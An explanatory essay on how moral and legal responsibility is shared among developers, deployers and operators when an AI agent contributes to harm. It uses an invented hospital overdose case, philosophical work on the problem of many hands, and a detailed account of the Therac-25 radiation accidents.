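# Assigning Responsibility When Humans and AI Agents Cause Harm Together

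## What it means to be responsible for a shared harm

When people and an AI agent cause harm together, it can be hard to work out who is responsible. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as changing a record or placing an order, rather than only answering questions. One company usually builds it, another organisation puts it to work, and several employees may handle its output before it affects anyone. If someone is injured, each of them had some part in it and can point to someone else. This difficulty is older than AI, and philosophers and engineers know it as the problem of many hands, in which a group causes a harm but no member seems responsible enough to be held to account.

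Part of the difficulty is that "responsibility" has several meanings. *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (Vincent, 2010) distinguishes six concepts of responsibility and uses the distinctions to locate the source of common disputes about it. Two people who disagree about whether a doctor "was responsible" may agree on every fact but mean different things by the word.

### An invented case

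In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent that reads patients' records and drafts drug orders in the prescribing software. For one patient the right dose is 5 milligrams, and the agent drafts an order for 50. No draft takes effect until a doctor approves it. A manager has set a quota of 300 approvals per ten-hour shift, which leaves the doctor on duty two minutes for each order and no time for anything else. She meets the quota, and this order is among the 300 she approves. Her click marks it "verified". A pharmacist sees the word, takes it to mean somebody has checked the dose, and releases the drug. A nurse gives it to the patient, who survives with permanent injuries.

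The company that built the agent is the developer. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the working conditions around it, here through the manager. The doctor is the operator, the person who runs, watches or approves the system's work when the harm occurs. Only an individual person can be an operator, not a company. The pharmacist and the nurse come close to being operators because either could stop the order, but neither works with the agent directly.

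### What "responsible" can mean

In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the different meanings of "responsible" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reprints. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. His doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning sane, and the courts found him legally responsible. The captain maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but storms can be responsible only as a cause. Nearly all of these kinds of responsibility fall on the captain in Hart's story, whereas in the hospital case they are split between different parties.

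Causation is the broadest of these senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends a test under which an act counts as a cause, even if not the main one, if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. The agent's draft, the approval, the release of the drug and the injection all pass. The quota passes only if the doctor would have caught the error with ten minutes to spare for each order, which an investigator would have to find out. Either way, the test produces a long list that includes the nurse simply for having given the drug.

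For Porter and colleagues, someone on the list is blameworthy only if they caused the harm and also failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care. A blameworthy person deserves resentment, punishment or a demand for apology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths but is not to blame for them, though she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

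A person can also be answerable for a harm without deserving blame. To be answerable is to owe an account of one's conduct to someone entitled to ask for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the replies the person may give. She may justify her conduct by arguing that there was nothing wrong with it, or excuse it by conceding the fault but giving a reason why blame would be unfair. She may also reply that the harm lay outside her role, or that her conduct did not produce it. She is open to blame only if none of these replies holds. The injured patient is entitled to ask for an account even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent wrote 50.

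Baum and colleagues go further and hold that answerability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on fault. They are writing about whoever sets an agent's instructions and limits in advance, and the nearest counterpart in the hospital is the manager. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for something only if they had the opportunity, in the situation at hand, to respond to the reasons against it. Nobody has that opportunity when the harm was unforeseeable. The reply, from Kiener's earlier work, is that they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. This seems right for a manager who had months to try out the approval process. It is less convincing for a nurse who had no say in how the hospital introduced the agent, though she can take her own precautions at the bedside.

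On this account, one person's greater responsibility also does not reduce anyone else's, so the manager and the developer can each be fully answerable for the same overdose. Baum and colleagues regard the remaining question of who should answer first as a manageable administrative matter. That may be optimistic, because a patient can write to five fully answerable parties and have each refer her to someone else.

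Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished. In common-law countries, the usual route to compensation is a negligence claim. The patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty covered. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs, so the hospital may have to pay for the doctor's mistake even if the hospital itself was not negligent. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product even if, as Johnson notes, it did everything possible to make the product safe. Contracts are less useful to the patient because, as Porter and colleagues point out, contractual duties are owed between the parties who signed, and the developer will rarely have promised her anything, whatever it promised the hospital.

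So far, this section has covered responsibility for past harm. A forward-looking duty to prevent or repair harm also comes with a role. Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for whether an employer has assigned such a duty sensibly: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other tasks. The doctor's duty to check every order fails the last two. At two minutes an order, she cannot examine a patient's record, consider the dose and see her other patients, and the quota conflicts with the care that the approval step is meant to provide.

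With a few more facts, each sense of responsibility applies to a different party. Suppose investigators find that the developer could not have predicted the tenfold error, that the doctor worked as carefully as anyone could at that pace, and that the manager had ignored two written complaints about the quota. The nurse's injection is then the last human cause of the injury, but the nurse did nothing wrong. The manager deserves the blame. The doctor still owes the patient an account of what she saw and did, and the hospital pays compensation. The developer is blameless on these facts but must correct the agent before it drafts another such order.

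### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet to deserve blame, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats them as jointly sufficient. The control condition concerns whether the person acted with enough freedom, and the knowledge condition concerns whether she was aware of what she was doing. In the entry's example, a man presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, breaking the arm of a woman standing on it. If he took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Full awareness would cover what he was doing, what made it wrong, what its consequences might be, and what he could have done instead. Philosophers dispute how much of this awareness is necessary for blame.

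On the facts of the hospital case as first given, the two conditions come out like this:

| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Could reject any one order; could not study all 300 | Did not notice the dose, though it was on her screen; knew she was approving orders at speed |
| Pharmacist | Could hold the drug and call the ward | Relied on "verified"; should have known if the job included checking doses independently |
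| Nurse | Could decline to give the drug and query it | Did not know; should have known if any trained nurse would recognise 50 milligrams as dangerous |
| Manager | None over this order; full control of the quota | Did not know of this order; could have worked out what two minutes allows |
| Developer | None over this order; control of design, testing and warnings | Depends on whether tests or earlier complaints had revealed tenfold errors |

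Nobody clearly meets both conditions for this overdose. The people close to the patient could have stopped it but did not know about it. The manager and the developer were better placed to see the general danger but had no direct control over the order.

That does not clear everyone, because people can be at fault for their own ignorance. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for something a person wrongly does or fails to do that leaves her ignorant later, such as throwing away the treadmill's manual unread. The doctor's benighting act may be approving orders she had barely looked at, and the manager's may be setting the quota without asking how long a proper check takes.

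Philosophers disagree sharply on this point. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that blame for the ignorance requires awareness too, so the doctor is at fault only if she realised, as she hurried, that hurrying was wrong. Critics find this far too lenient, because a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though the allergy never crossed her mind. They add that, on Zimmerman's view, people could escape blame by not thinking about whether what they do is right. This objection is especially strong in organisations, where a manager who never asks about approval times would be less open to blame than one who asks and is worried by the answer.

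Whether someone is responsible also depends on how specific their foresight must be. Some philosophers require a belief that the specific kind of injury that occurred might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might be hurt. A manager who understood that rushed checks let errors through meets the looser standard but perhaps not the stricter one.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that losing control does not always excuse a person. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control of the car at that moment, but he knew the risk when he chose to drive, and he is responsible for having taken it. The same reasoning applies to a manager or developer who sets an agent running, knowing that it will sometimes err. The chapter names the user as the most obvious culprit, giving the example of a commander who deploys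 an autonomous weapon. That claim needs care in a hospital, where the commander's counterpart is the hospital itself and not the doctor, who chose neither the agent nor the quota. The chapter also concedes that truly unforeseeable consequences may leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which responsibility seems due though no human meets the conditions for it.

### Why the agent does not answer for itself

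The error began with the agent, but nobody currently treats the agent as a party that can answer for it or be punished. The legal reason is that, as Porter and colleagues report, AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, so they cannot owe legal duties or be liable.

Writers give different moral reasons for not holding an AI system responsible. Porter and colleagues argue that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues mainly that punishment has no point if its target cannot feel it or otherwise be affected by it. Another argument treats blame as a kind of communication. In Gary Watson's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*, a moral demand makes sense only if the person who receives it can understand it. A language model will produce a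 fluent explanation of the 50 milligrams if asked, but Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that such text does not amount to taking responsibility, because a model does not own its outputs as commitments and is not guided by reasons in producing them. Some philosophers dispute these arguments. In research described in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Frank Martela argues that generative AI agents already have goal-directed agency, genuine choice and control over their actions.

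An AI agent could have legal status without being able to feel pain, as companies do. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest giving some AI agents a status that would let courts sanction them, much as maritime courts can seize and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. They are mainly concerned with agents that have no owner, or none that anyone can find. The hospital's agent has an owner, and making it a separate legal person might do harm. Claudio Zucca points out, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners could split their activity among many of them, each with too little money to compensate a victim.

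Some American legislators want to rule out holding AI systems themselves responsible. A bill introduced in the Missouri Senate, SB 859, excludes AI systems from the definition of a person and, according to the news report *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, would make an AI system's owner legally responsible for any harm the system causes. But the bill defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system. On its face, that definition covers the developer and the hospital, and arguably the doctor, so it leaves open which of them is responsible.

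### Nobody, or the wrong person

In the hospital case, it is possible that nobody answers for the harm. The doctor cites the quota, and the manager replies that a doctor approved every order. The developer points to instructions that tell hospitals to have a clinician check each draft, and the pharmacist points to the word "verified". All of them may be telling the truth. Porter and colleagues add that companies and institutions can also avoid blame by citing the AI system's complexity and independence, as if responsibility had passed to the machine.

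The opposite outcome is that the wrong person is held responsible. Porter and colleagues describe how a clinician who acts on a faulty AI recommendation risks bearing all of the liability, partly because the nearest human is often the easiest to sue and partly because that person's failure to step in is the easiest to see. The hospital could dismiss the doctor within a week. She may well be partly at fault, and the patient would have someone to blame. But the next doctor would start the shift with the same agent and the same 300 orders, and no one would have made the manager explain the quota.

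## How responsibility thins out among many people

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government policy in many different ways, which makes it hard to call any one of them responsible for it. Earlier philosophers writing about public life had tended to picture a single official agonising over a hard choice. When Thompson reprinted the essay in *Restoring Responsibility*, he kept its claim that the difficulty of assigning responsibility exists "even in principle", so better record-keeping alone would not remove it.

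The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens applied the idea to complex organisations in general. His *Public Accountability* (2005) describes how a decision crosses one desk after another. New staff follow what they take to be the rules, add some of their own, and often leave before anyone discovers that the additions work badly. He calls the result a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In the hospital case, the manager who set the quota of 300 approvals might have left before the overdose, and a successor would have found the number already in the rota.

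Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart brought the problem to engineering in their 2015 book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, which a reviewer summarised for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They define the problem more strictly than Thompson does, saying it arises only when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any individual member responsible. Thompson's wording also covers cases where some members are responsible but hard to identify.

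The book also covers very loose groups, such as the "occasional collection", which has no common aim but whose members could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent a harm. The developer and the hospital arguably fit this description, since a contract connects them but neither is part of the other.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the argument to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. She described four barriers to accountability, which she restated with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022).

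Software is especially prone to the problem of many hands, the first of the four, because a finished product usually contains code from several teams and companies, some of it written years earlier for another purpose. When a fault lies in how two sound parts fit together, each team can show that its own part works.

The barrier Nissenbaum called "bugs" is developers' tendency to treat each fault as bad luck because all software has faults. But someone may still have been able to prevent a particular fault or limit its effects. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that an executive who did not foresee a specific mistake is still at fault if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, a developer who says that every agent makes errors has admitted that errors were probable, and still has to explain why the software accepted ten times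 the right dose without a warning.

People can also scapegoat the computer, blaming it as if it were a moral actor. This works because the computer is one of the causes, and often the most visible one. "The system made an error" sounds like a complete explanation of the overdose, and someone who accepts it has no reason to ask who tested the system or who decided that two minutes was long enough to check its work.

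Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim the full rights of an owner, including charging for a product and forbidding copying, but their licence terms disclaim responsibility for what the product does. The hospital accepted those terms, so it may be unable to recover from the developer the compensation it pays the patient.

The barrier of many hands exists because many people build software together, and no reform will change that. The other three barriers are excuses and contract terms that courts, legislators and large customers can refuse to accept. Refusing them would give a company a reason to find out who inside it was at fault, although the refusal alone would not reveal who that was.

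### How a chain leaves nobody to blame

Several different failures go by the name of many hands, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes no single person has all the relevant knowledge. TU Delft's engineering-ethics course *The Problem of Many Hands* gives the example of firefighters' clothing made from a promising new material. Four people are involved, including the designer, the fire brigade's director and the employee who cleans the clothes. The material turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder, and the cleaner dies. The course concludes that none of the four is responsible. That seems generous to the designer, who must have known that the clothes would be washed and could have asked what they would be washed with.

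In *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, the statistician Alex Reinhart treats harm that nobody could have foreseen, even with all the facts, as a separate problem of "many causes". One way to distinguish it from a problem of many hands is to imagine a single person who did every job in the chain and knew everything its members knew. If she would have foreseen the harm, the problem lies in how the organisation divided the work; if not, dividing it differently would probably not have helped. Philosophers disagree about whether the responsibility gaps they attribute to AI are only cases of many hands.

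In other cases everyone knows enough, but each contribution is small. Suppose the quota had started at 150 approvals a shift and six managers in turn had each raised it by 25. Together they would have cut the time for each check from four minutes to two, but no single increase would have cut it by more than 35 seconds. Each manager could say that their own increase made no difference. Indiana University's *Who is responsible* answers this kind of excuse with the example of two assassins who agree to shoot their victim at the same moment. If each assassin could escape blame because the other's bullet would have been enough, anyone could escape blame for a crime by recruiting one more accomplice than it needed.

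The answer may change if the other contributors are innocent. In an example from *Being implicated* (2021), a usually reliable source wrongly tells a large group that a paint solvent is safe, and they pour far more of it into a lake than is needed to kill the fish. Adam knows it is toxic but pours in a little too. *Being implicated* argues that he deserves indignation for his recklessness but not for the dead fish, although he would deserve it for both if the others had been equally culpable. On this view, whether the sixth manager is to blame for the patient's injury depends partly on whether the first five should have known better.

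A chain can also fail because each person relies on someone else's check. Suppose the doctor and the pharmacist each miss one dangerous order in ten. If they check independently, both will miss about one in a hundred. If the pharmacist releases whatever the doctor has marked "verified", the hospital still officially has two checks, but one dangerous order in ten gets through. This can happen without either person being lazy, since hospitals could not function if nobody trusted a colleague's work.

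Finally, some tasks are assigned to nobody. Suppose the developer updates the agent and leaves the hospital to test the new version. The hospital's IT department tests whether the software runs, and the pharmacy assumes that IT has also tested the doses. No one has neglected an assigned duty, so any blame belongs to whoever should have assigned the task. People in this position may not notice the omission. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (2023) observes that when many people take part in an activity, individuals tend to play down the ethical implications of their own actions.

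### Responsibility voids

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have studied whether people can bring about an outcome together without any of them being responsible for it, which they call a responsibility void. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold a person responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met. She must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Her conduct must have been a cause of the outcome, under the same test of causation that Porter and colleagues recommend. And she must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make her a cause, whether or not it would have prevented the outcome.

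Suppose a three-member committee at the hospital votes on whether the AI agent is accurate, secure and affordable. The hospital will buy it if a majority says yes to each question.

| Member | Accurate? | Secure? | Affordable? | Thinks the hospital should buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The hospital buys it |

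Every member opposes the purchase, and it goes through anyway. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that in cases like this no individual is responsible. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any one member could have blocked this purchase by voting no on all three questions. They accept that no one would be responsible if it were wrong to vote against one's honest opinion, and they call this a "normative" void because a moral rule creates it. They think such strategic voting is reasonable, but it looks less reasonable on a committee that exists to give honest answers about safety. The hospital could avoid the dispute by adding a final vote on the purchase itself, because all three members would vote no.

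A plain yes-or-no vote does not normally produce a void. Voting no can only make approval less likely, so every member can safely avoid contributing to it, and the proposal cannot pass unless someone votes yes. The exception is what Braham and van Hees call an "epistemic" void, in which each member has a justified but false belief that rules out the actual circumstances.

Responsibility voids arise more easily when there is no safe option. In one of their examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or Café Central. Each guesses, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible, because the other place was just as likely to be wrong. Something similar could happen in the hospital if the doctor and the pharmacist each had time for one check and could not confer. Both might check for allergies, leaving nobody to check the dose. Neither had a better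 option, but the person who arranged the work could have let them confer. The void may therefore disappear once an investigator includes that person.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) called it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle. The more cautious *Voids or Fragmentation* concedes that their reasons for thinking voids are rare are not very convincing outside committees, where most work with AI agents happens.

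The main result of *Voids or Fragmentation* is that any procedure for combining people's choices will sometimes fragment responsibility if voids are impossible and no one person can force every outcome. Fragmentation means that people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In the paper's example, an economics department is choosing between Ben and Alice, who work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in Ben's favour. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

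The theorem assumes that nearly any feature of an outcome might matter morally. Its authors admit that this is demanding, but add that the proof does not need every feature. If they are right, an organisation that shares out decisions cannot guarantee both that someone is always responsible and that everyone responsible answers for the same thing. This may not be a serious problem for the hospital, since it seems right that the manager should answer for the pace of work and the doctor for the approval. But they can then argue about whose part was worse.

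### A problem of evidence

Another view is that someone is usually responsible, but outsiders cannot tell who. Van Hees starts from this assumption in the project *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*. Investigators lack information and gathering it is expensive, so the task is to design a procedure that reveals who was responsible.

Much of the hospital case fits this description. Suppose a log showed that the order was on the doctor's screen for four seconds, and an email showed the manager dismissing a complaint about the quota. Those two records would do more to settle who was responsible than most theories of blame could. Without them, an outsider has a plausible story for each of the five parties and little basis for choosing among them.

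Investigators sometimes have evidence against individuals but decide not to use it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individual officials. One of its chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". The commission concluded that agencies had not shared information, but Thompson complains that its report did not identify who had failed to share it, so readers could not tell which posts needed to change. He wanted the names mainly to identify those posts, and thought that some of the individuals might deserve to be excused.

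Even a complete record would not be enough to decide whether honest voting excuses the purchasing committee, or how to compare a doctor's haste with a manager's indifference. But investigators seldom have a complete record, and when no one is held responsible for a harm, the reason is probably more often missing evidence than a true responsibility void. Missing evidence is also easier to fix, provided that the organisation starts keeping records before anything goes wrong.

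### Three answers

In a 1980 essay, Thompson rejected the two usual answers to the problem, which were to hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. He preferred to hold individuals responsible for their own actions.

Bovens's book *The Quest for Responsibility* calls the hierarchical answer "one for all". The head of the organisation answers for whatever it does, so outsiders don't have to reconstruct who did what. But the head may have known nothing about the decision, and accepting responsibility can be an empty gesture. Thompson observes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often ends there. A hospital director could apologise for the overdose but leave the quota in place.

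The hierarchical answer is more convincing if the charge against the director is narrower. By Thompson's standard for pleas of ignorance, the director should have expected hurried staff to make mistakes, and owes an explanation, not just an apology, for why nobody measured how long a proper check takes.

Holding the organisation itself responsible has practical advantages. Nobody has to identify the guilty individuals, and the organisation is usually best able to pay compensation and make reforms. Thompson doubts that it matters much whether an organisation is a moral agent like a person, since a court can fine it either way. Bovens is more worried about whether the penalty works. The organisation may not learn from it, because it tends to put its other objectives ahead of outside standards. The penalty may come too late or fall on innocent members, and if the hospital is public, taxpayers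 pay the fine. When Bovens wrote, most European countries also gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution.

Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because that treats its members as all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. But he also gives the best argument for holding the organisation partly responsible. After a large oil spill, investigators could blame each person as much as they deserved, and the damage would still exceed the sum of their faults. It would be unfair to make individuals pay for the rest, but the victims still need compensation.

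The third answer holds each person to their own role. Thompson thinks this can be done in many more cases than people suppose, because many familiar excuses are weak. If "someone else would have done it" excused one official, it would excuse each possible replacement too, and nobody would be responsible. "I had no choice" usually means that the choices were bad, as they were for Aristotle's sea captain, who had to throw his cargo overboard or lose his ship. The right response is to ask which options the person really had. The doctor could have slowed down and missed the quota, or complained about it, and how much blame she deserves depends on the consequences she would have faced for either.

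The most serious difficulty with this answer is that some people's roles are much easier to examine than others'. The doctor's approval is in the log under her name, but no log records that the manager never asked about approval times. Bovens lists superiors, courts and inspectors among those who may call public managers to account, along with professional peers for managers who belong to a profession. A doctor can face all of these, while a manager with no professional licence doesn't answer to professional peers. An organisation could therefore apply the same rule to everyone and still punish mostly operators.

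Clearer roles would help, and van de Poel and colleagues suggest letting people help decide how responsibilities are divided among them. Their reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people with different moral views would agree on a fair division. Thompson's proposal depends less on agreement. He wants organisations to give particular people "design responsibility", a duty to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. This responsibility has to be forward-looking, because a search for whoever designed a faulty process runs into the problem of many hands again. The people who knew about the fault may not have been the ones with the power to fix it.

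Thompson admits that this means creating more hands, though with more precise duties. The overseers must also be independent of the people they oversee yet know the organisation well, and much of that knowledge comes from friendships with colleagues. In the hospital, an overseer might have timed the approvals and warned the manager in writing that two minutes was too short. If she had no power to change the quota, the manager could have ignored her. But her warning would have taken away the manager's best excuse, which was not knowing how little a doctor can check in that time.

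## Therac-25: who could have stopped the overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25, the radiotherapy machine in Nissenbaum's main example. Eleven were used in the United States and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they overdosed six cancer patients.

Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced together from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, was also an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, according to *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article that draws on interviews with physicists at the hospitals.

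A normal treatment was about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads can kill if the whole body receives it. The doses below are later estimates.

| Date | Place | Dose (rads) | What happened to the patient | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer | Unknown, probably software |
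| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Skin grafts, minor disability | Unknown |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died after five months | Editing fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000, perhaps 25,000 | Died after three weeks | Editing fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April, already terminally ill | Probably a different software fault |

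### The fault at Tyler

The machine worked in two modes. For shallow tumours it used a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it produced X-rays, which took an electron beam about 100 times stronger because a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient absorbed most of it. A turntable carried the equipment for both modes. The great danger was that the machine might fire the strong beam while the target and filter were not in its path.

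On 21 March 1986, a patient at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was due to receive 180 rads of electrons on his upper back. Leveson and Turner reconstruct what went wrong from AECL's own description of the software:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, since most treatments used X-rays, and moved to the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that she had finished entering data, and stored the mode in a variable that several of its routines shared.
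2. One routine began to set the beam for X-rays. This included adjusting a group of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom. The routine should have kept looking for changes, but because of a programming error it stopped looking after the first magnet.
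4. Another routine did read the new mode and turned the turntable to the electron position. The beam was still set for X-rays, and the program never compared the two.
5. The screen showed electron mode, the word "verified" and the message "beam ready". The operator pressed "B" to turn on the beam.

"Verified" meant only that the settings the operator had typed matched the ones she had made by hand in the treatment room. As in the hospital case, the word gave the false impression that the dose had been checked.

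The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The hospital's manual did not explain the message, which was labelled only "dose input 2" on a sheet on the side of the machine. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it, so the display showed only 6 of 202 units delivered, which suggested the dose was too low. The machine also classed the fault as a "treatment pause", the less serious of its two kinds of stop, which the operator could clear by pressing "P" for "proceed". She did, and the beam came on again.

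The patient felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when a second one hit him. The operator was in another room and could not see or hear him, because the video monitor had no power and the intercom was broken. She learned something was wrong when he pounded on the door.

Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom worked, so she heard him moaning and ran in without pressing "P", but the single exposure killed him. So a working intercom in March might not have saved the first man either.

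### What each person knew and could do

One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from code for an earlier machine, the Therac-6. He could have added a routine that checked whether the turntable was in the right position for the beam. It is unclear whether he knew how much depended on his program, because he left AECL in 1986 and its employees told lawyers that they knew nothing about his training or experience. The parties settled the lawsuit before the lawyers could question him.

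AECL's decision to rely on the programmer's code mattered more than his mistake. The previous model, the Therac-20, contained the same error but also had hardware interlocks, which keep the beam off unless the equipment is set correctly. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew as often as three times a week when a new class started, then hardly at all for months. After the Tyler overdoses, he traced the blown fuses to the same error. New students triggered it by correcting their entries in odd ways, and each time the protective circuits stopped the beam before it could hurt anyone. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these circuits on the Therac-25, since the computer could do the monitoring. Leveson and Turner could not obtain details of how AECL managed its software development, and they do not say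 who made that choice.

AECL's safety analysts had a good opportunity to recognize the danger in March 1983, when they drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces each possible accident back to the failures that could cause it. They left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. They could have seen the danger without finding the error, by asking what would happen if the program contained one. After the accidents, AECL commissioned a new analysis that included the software, and it produced a list of ten hardware changes.

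AECL's support staff heard from one hospital after another. After the first overdose, in Marietta, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Its engineers told him three days later that it could not. Still told Rose that he then raised his concern with colleagues and a professional organisation, and that someone from AECL telephoned to warn him that he was committing libel unless he had proof. This is one man's recollection nine years later, but it is consistent with how AECL treated other hospitals.

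At Hamilton, the machine stopped five times in a row, showing "no dose" each time. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. They redesigned the switch system, and AECL told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL admitted that it could only suspect the cause.

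The claim did harm at Yakima, where a patient developed striped burns that December. The staff were so unwilling to suspect the machine that they X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they wrote to AECL, the company replied with two pages of technical reasons why the Therac-25 could not be responsible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later explained that they had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned after such an improvement in safety.

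After the first Tyler overdose, according to the physicist there, AECL staff again said that an overdose was impossible and that they knew of no others. By then the company knew about Hamilton and about Yakima's complaint, and the Marietta patient had sued it four months earlier. Individual employees may still have believed what they said, since FDA investigators found that AECL had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents. But then they would have been assuring hospitals of something they had no way of knowing, and they would be at fault for their ignorance as well as for the assurance. AECL told Rose that it had reacted quickly and that Leveson and Turner's article was inaccurate in places, but it declined to say where.

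The Tyler physicist, Fritz Hager, could keep the machine out of use. The centre shut it down for testing the day after the March overdose, and AECL's engineers spent a day trying to produce Malfunction 54 without success. They suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. An independent engineering firm ruled that out, Hager found the calibration satisfactory, and treatment resumed on 7 April, four days before the second overdose. Hager had reason to wait, because a patient had been injured and nobody had properly explained the error message. But if AECL had told him about Marietta, Hamilton and Yakima, he would have known of four similar injuries instead of one, and he would very likely not have restarted the machine. The broken intercom and the dead monitor were the hospital's own failures.

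The operators knew least about the danger, and many of their habits came from how AECL had designed the machine. Trainers had told an operator involved in one of the overdoses that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. She testified that malfunctions were so common that she had stopped reacting to them. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. After early users complained that entering a treatment took too long, AECL also made fast typing easy by letting them confirm each value with the return key.

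The operator could have called the physicist when she saw a message she did not understand. But if operators had done that every time, the machine would have treated few patients, and this time the display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Computing Cases' *Summary of Operator Interview* gives some idea of the pressure on operators. The anonymous therapist interviewed, who had worked on an older Therac model, describes clinics where operators without a physicist at hand might deliver one dose in twelve parts, clearing a fault each time. She first heard of the accidents at a conference in 1990, in a lecture about how many times an operator should try to resume treatment, a number AECL's designers had already set at five.

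Regulators had more power than anyone at the hospitals, but the American regulator, the FDA, had very little information. It had allowed the Therac-25 onto the market after AECL notified it that the machine was substantially equivalent to an existing product. Manufacturers had to report injuries but hospitals did not, and the FDA apparently heard about the Marietta overdose only after the ones in Tyler.

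Gordon Symonds, a physicist at Canada's radiation protection bureau, examined the machine after the Hamilton accident. In November 1985 the bureau asked AECL to make the machine end treatment after a dose fault and to add an independent check on the turntable. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three but did not add the check. The bureau had the legal power to insist but had not used it by March. Ending treatment after a dose fault would have spared the first Tyler patient his second exposure, but not his first. The turntable check would probably not have helped him, because the machine produced the wrong beam with the turntable correctly positioned for electrons.

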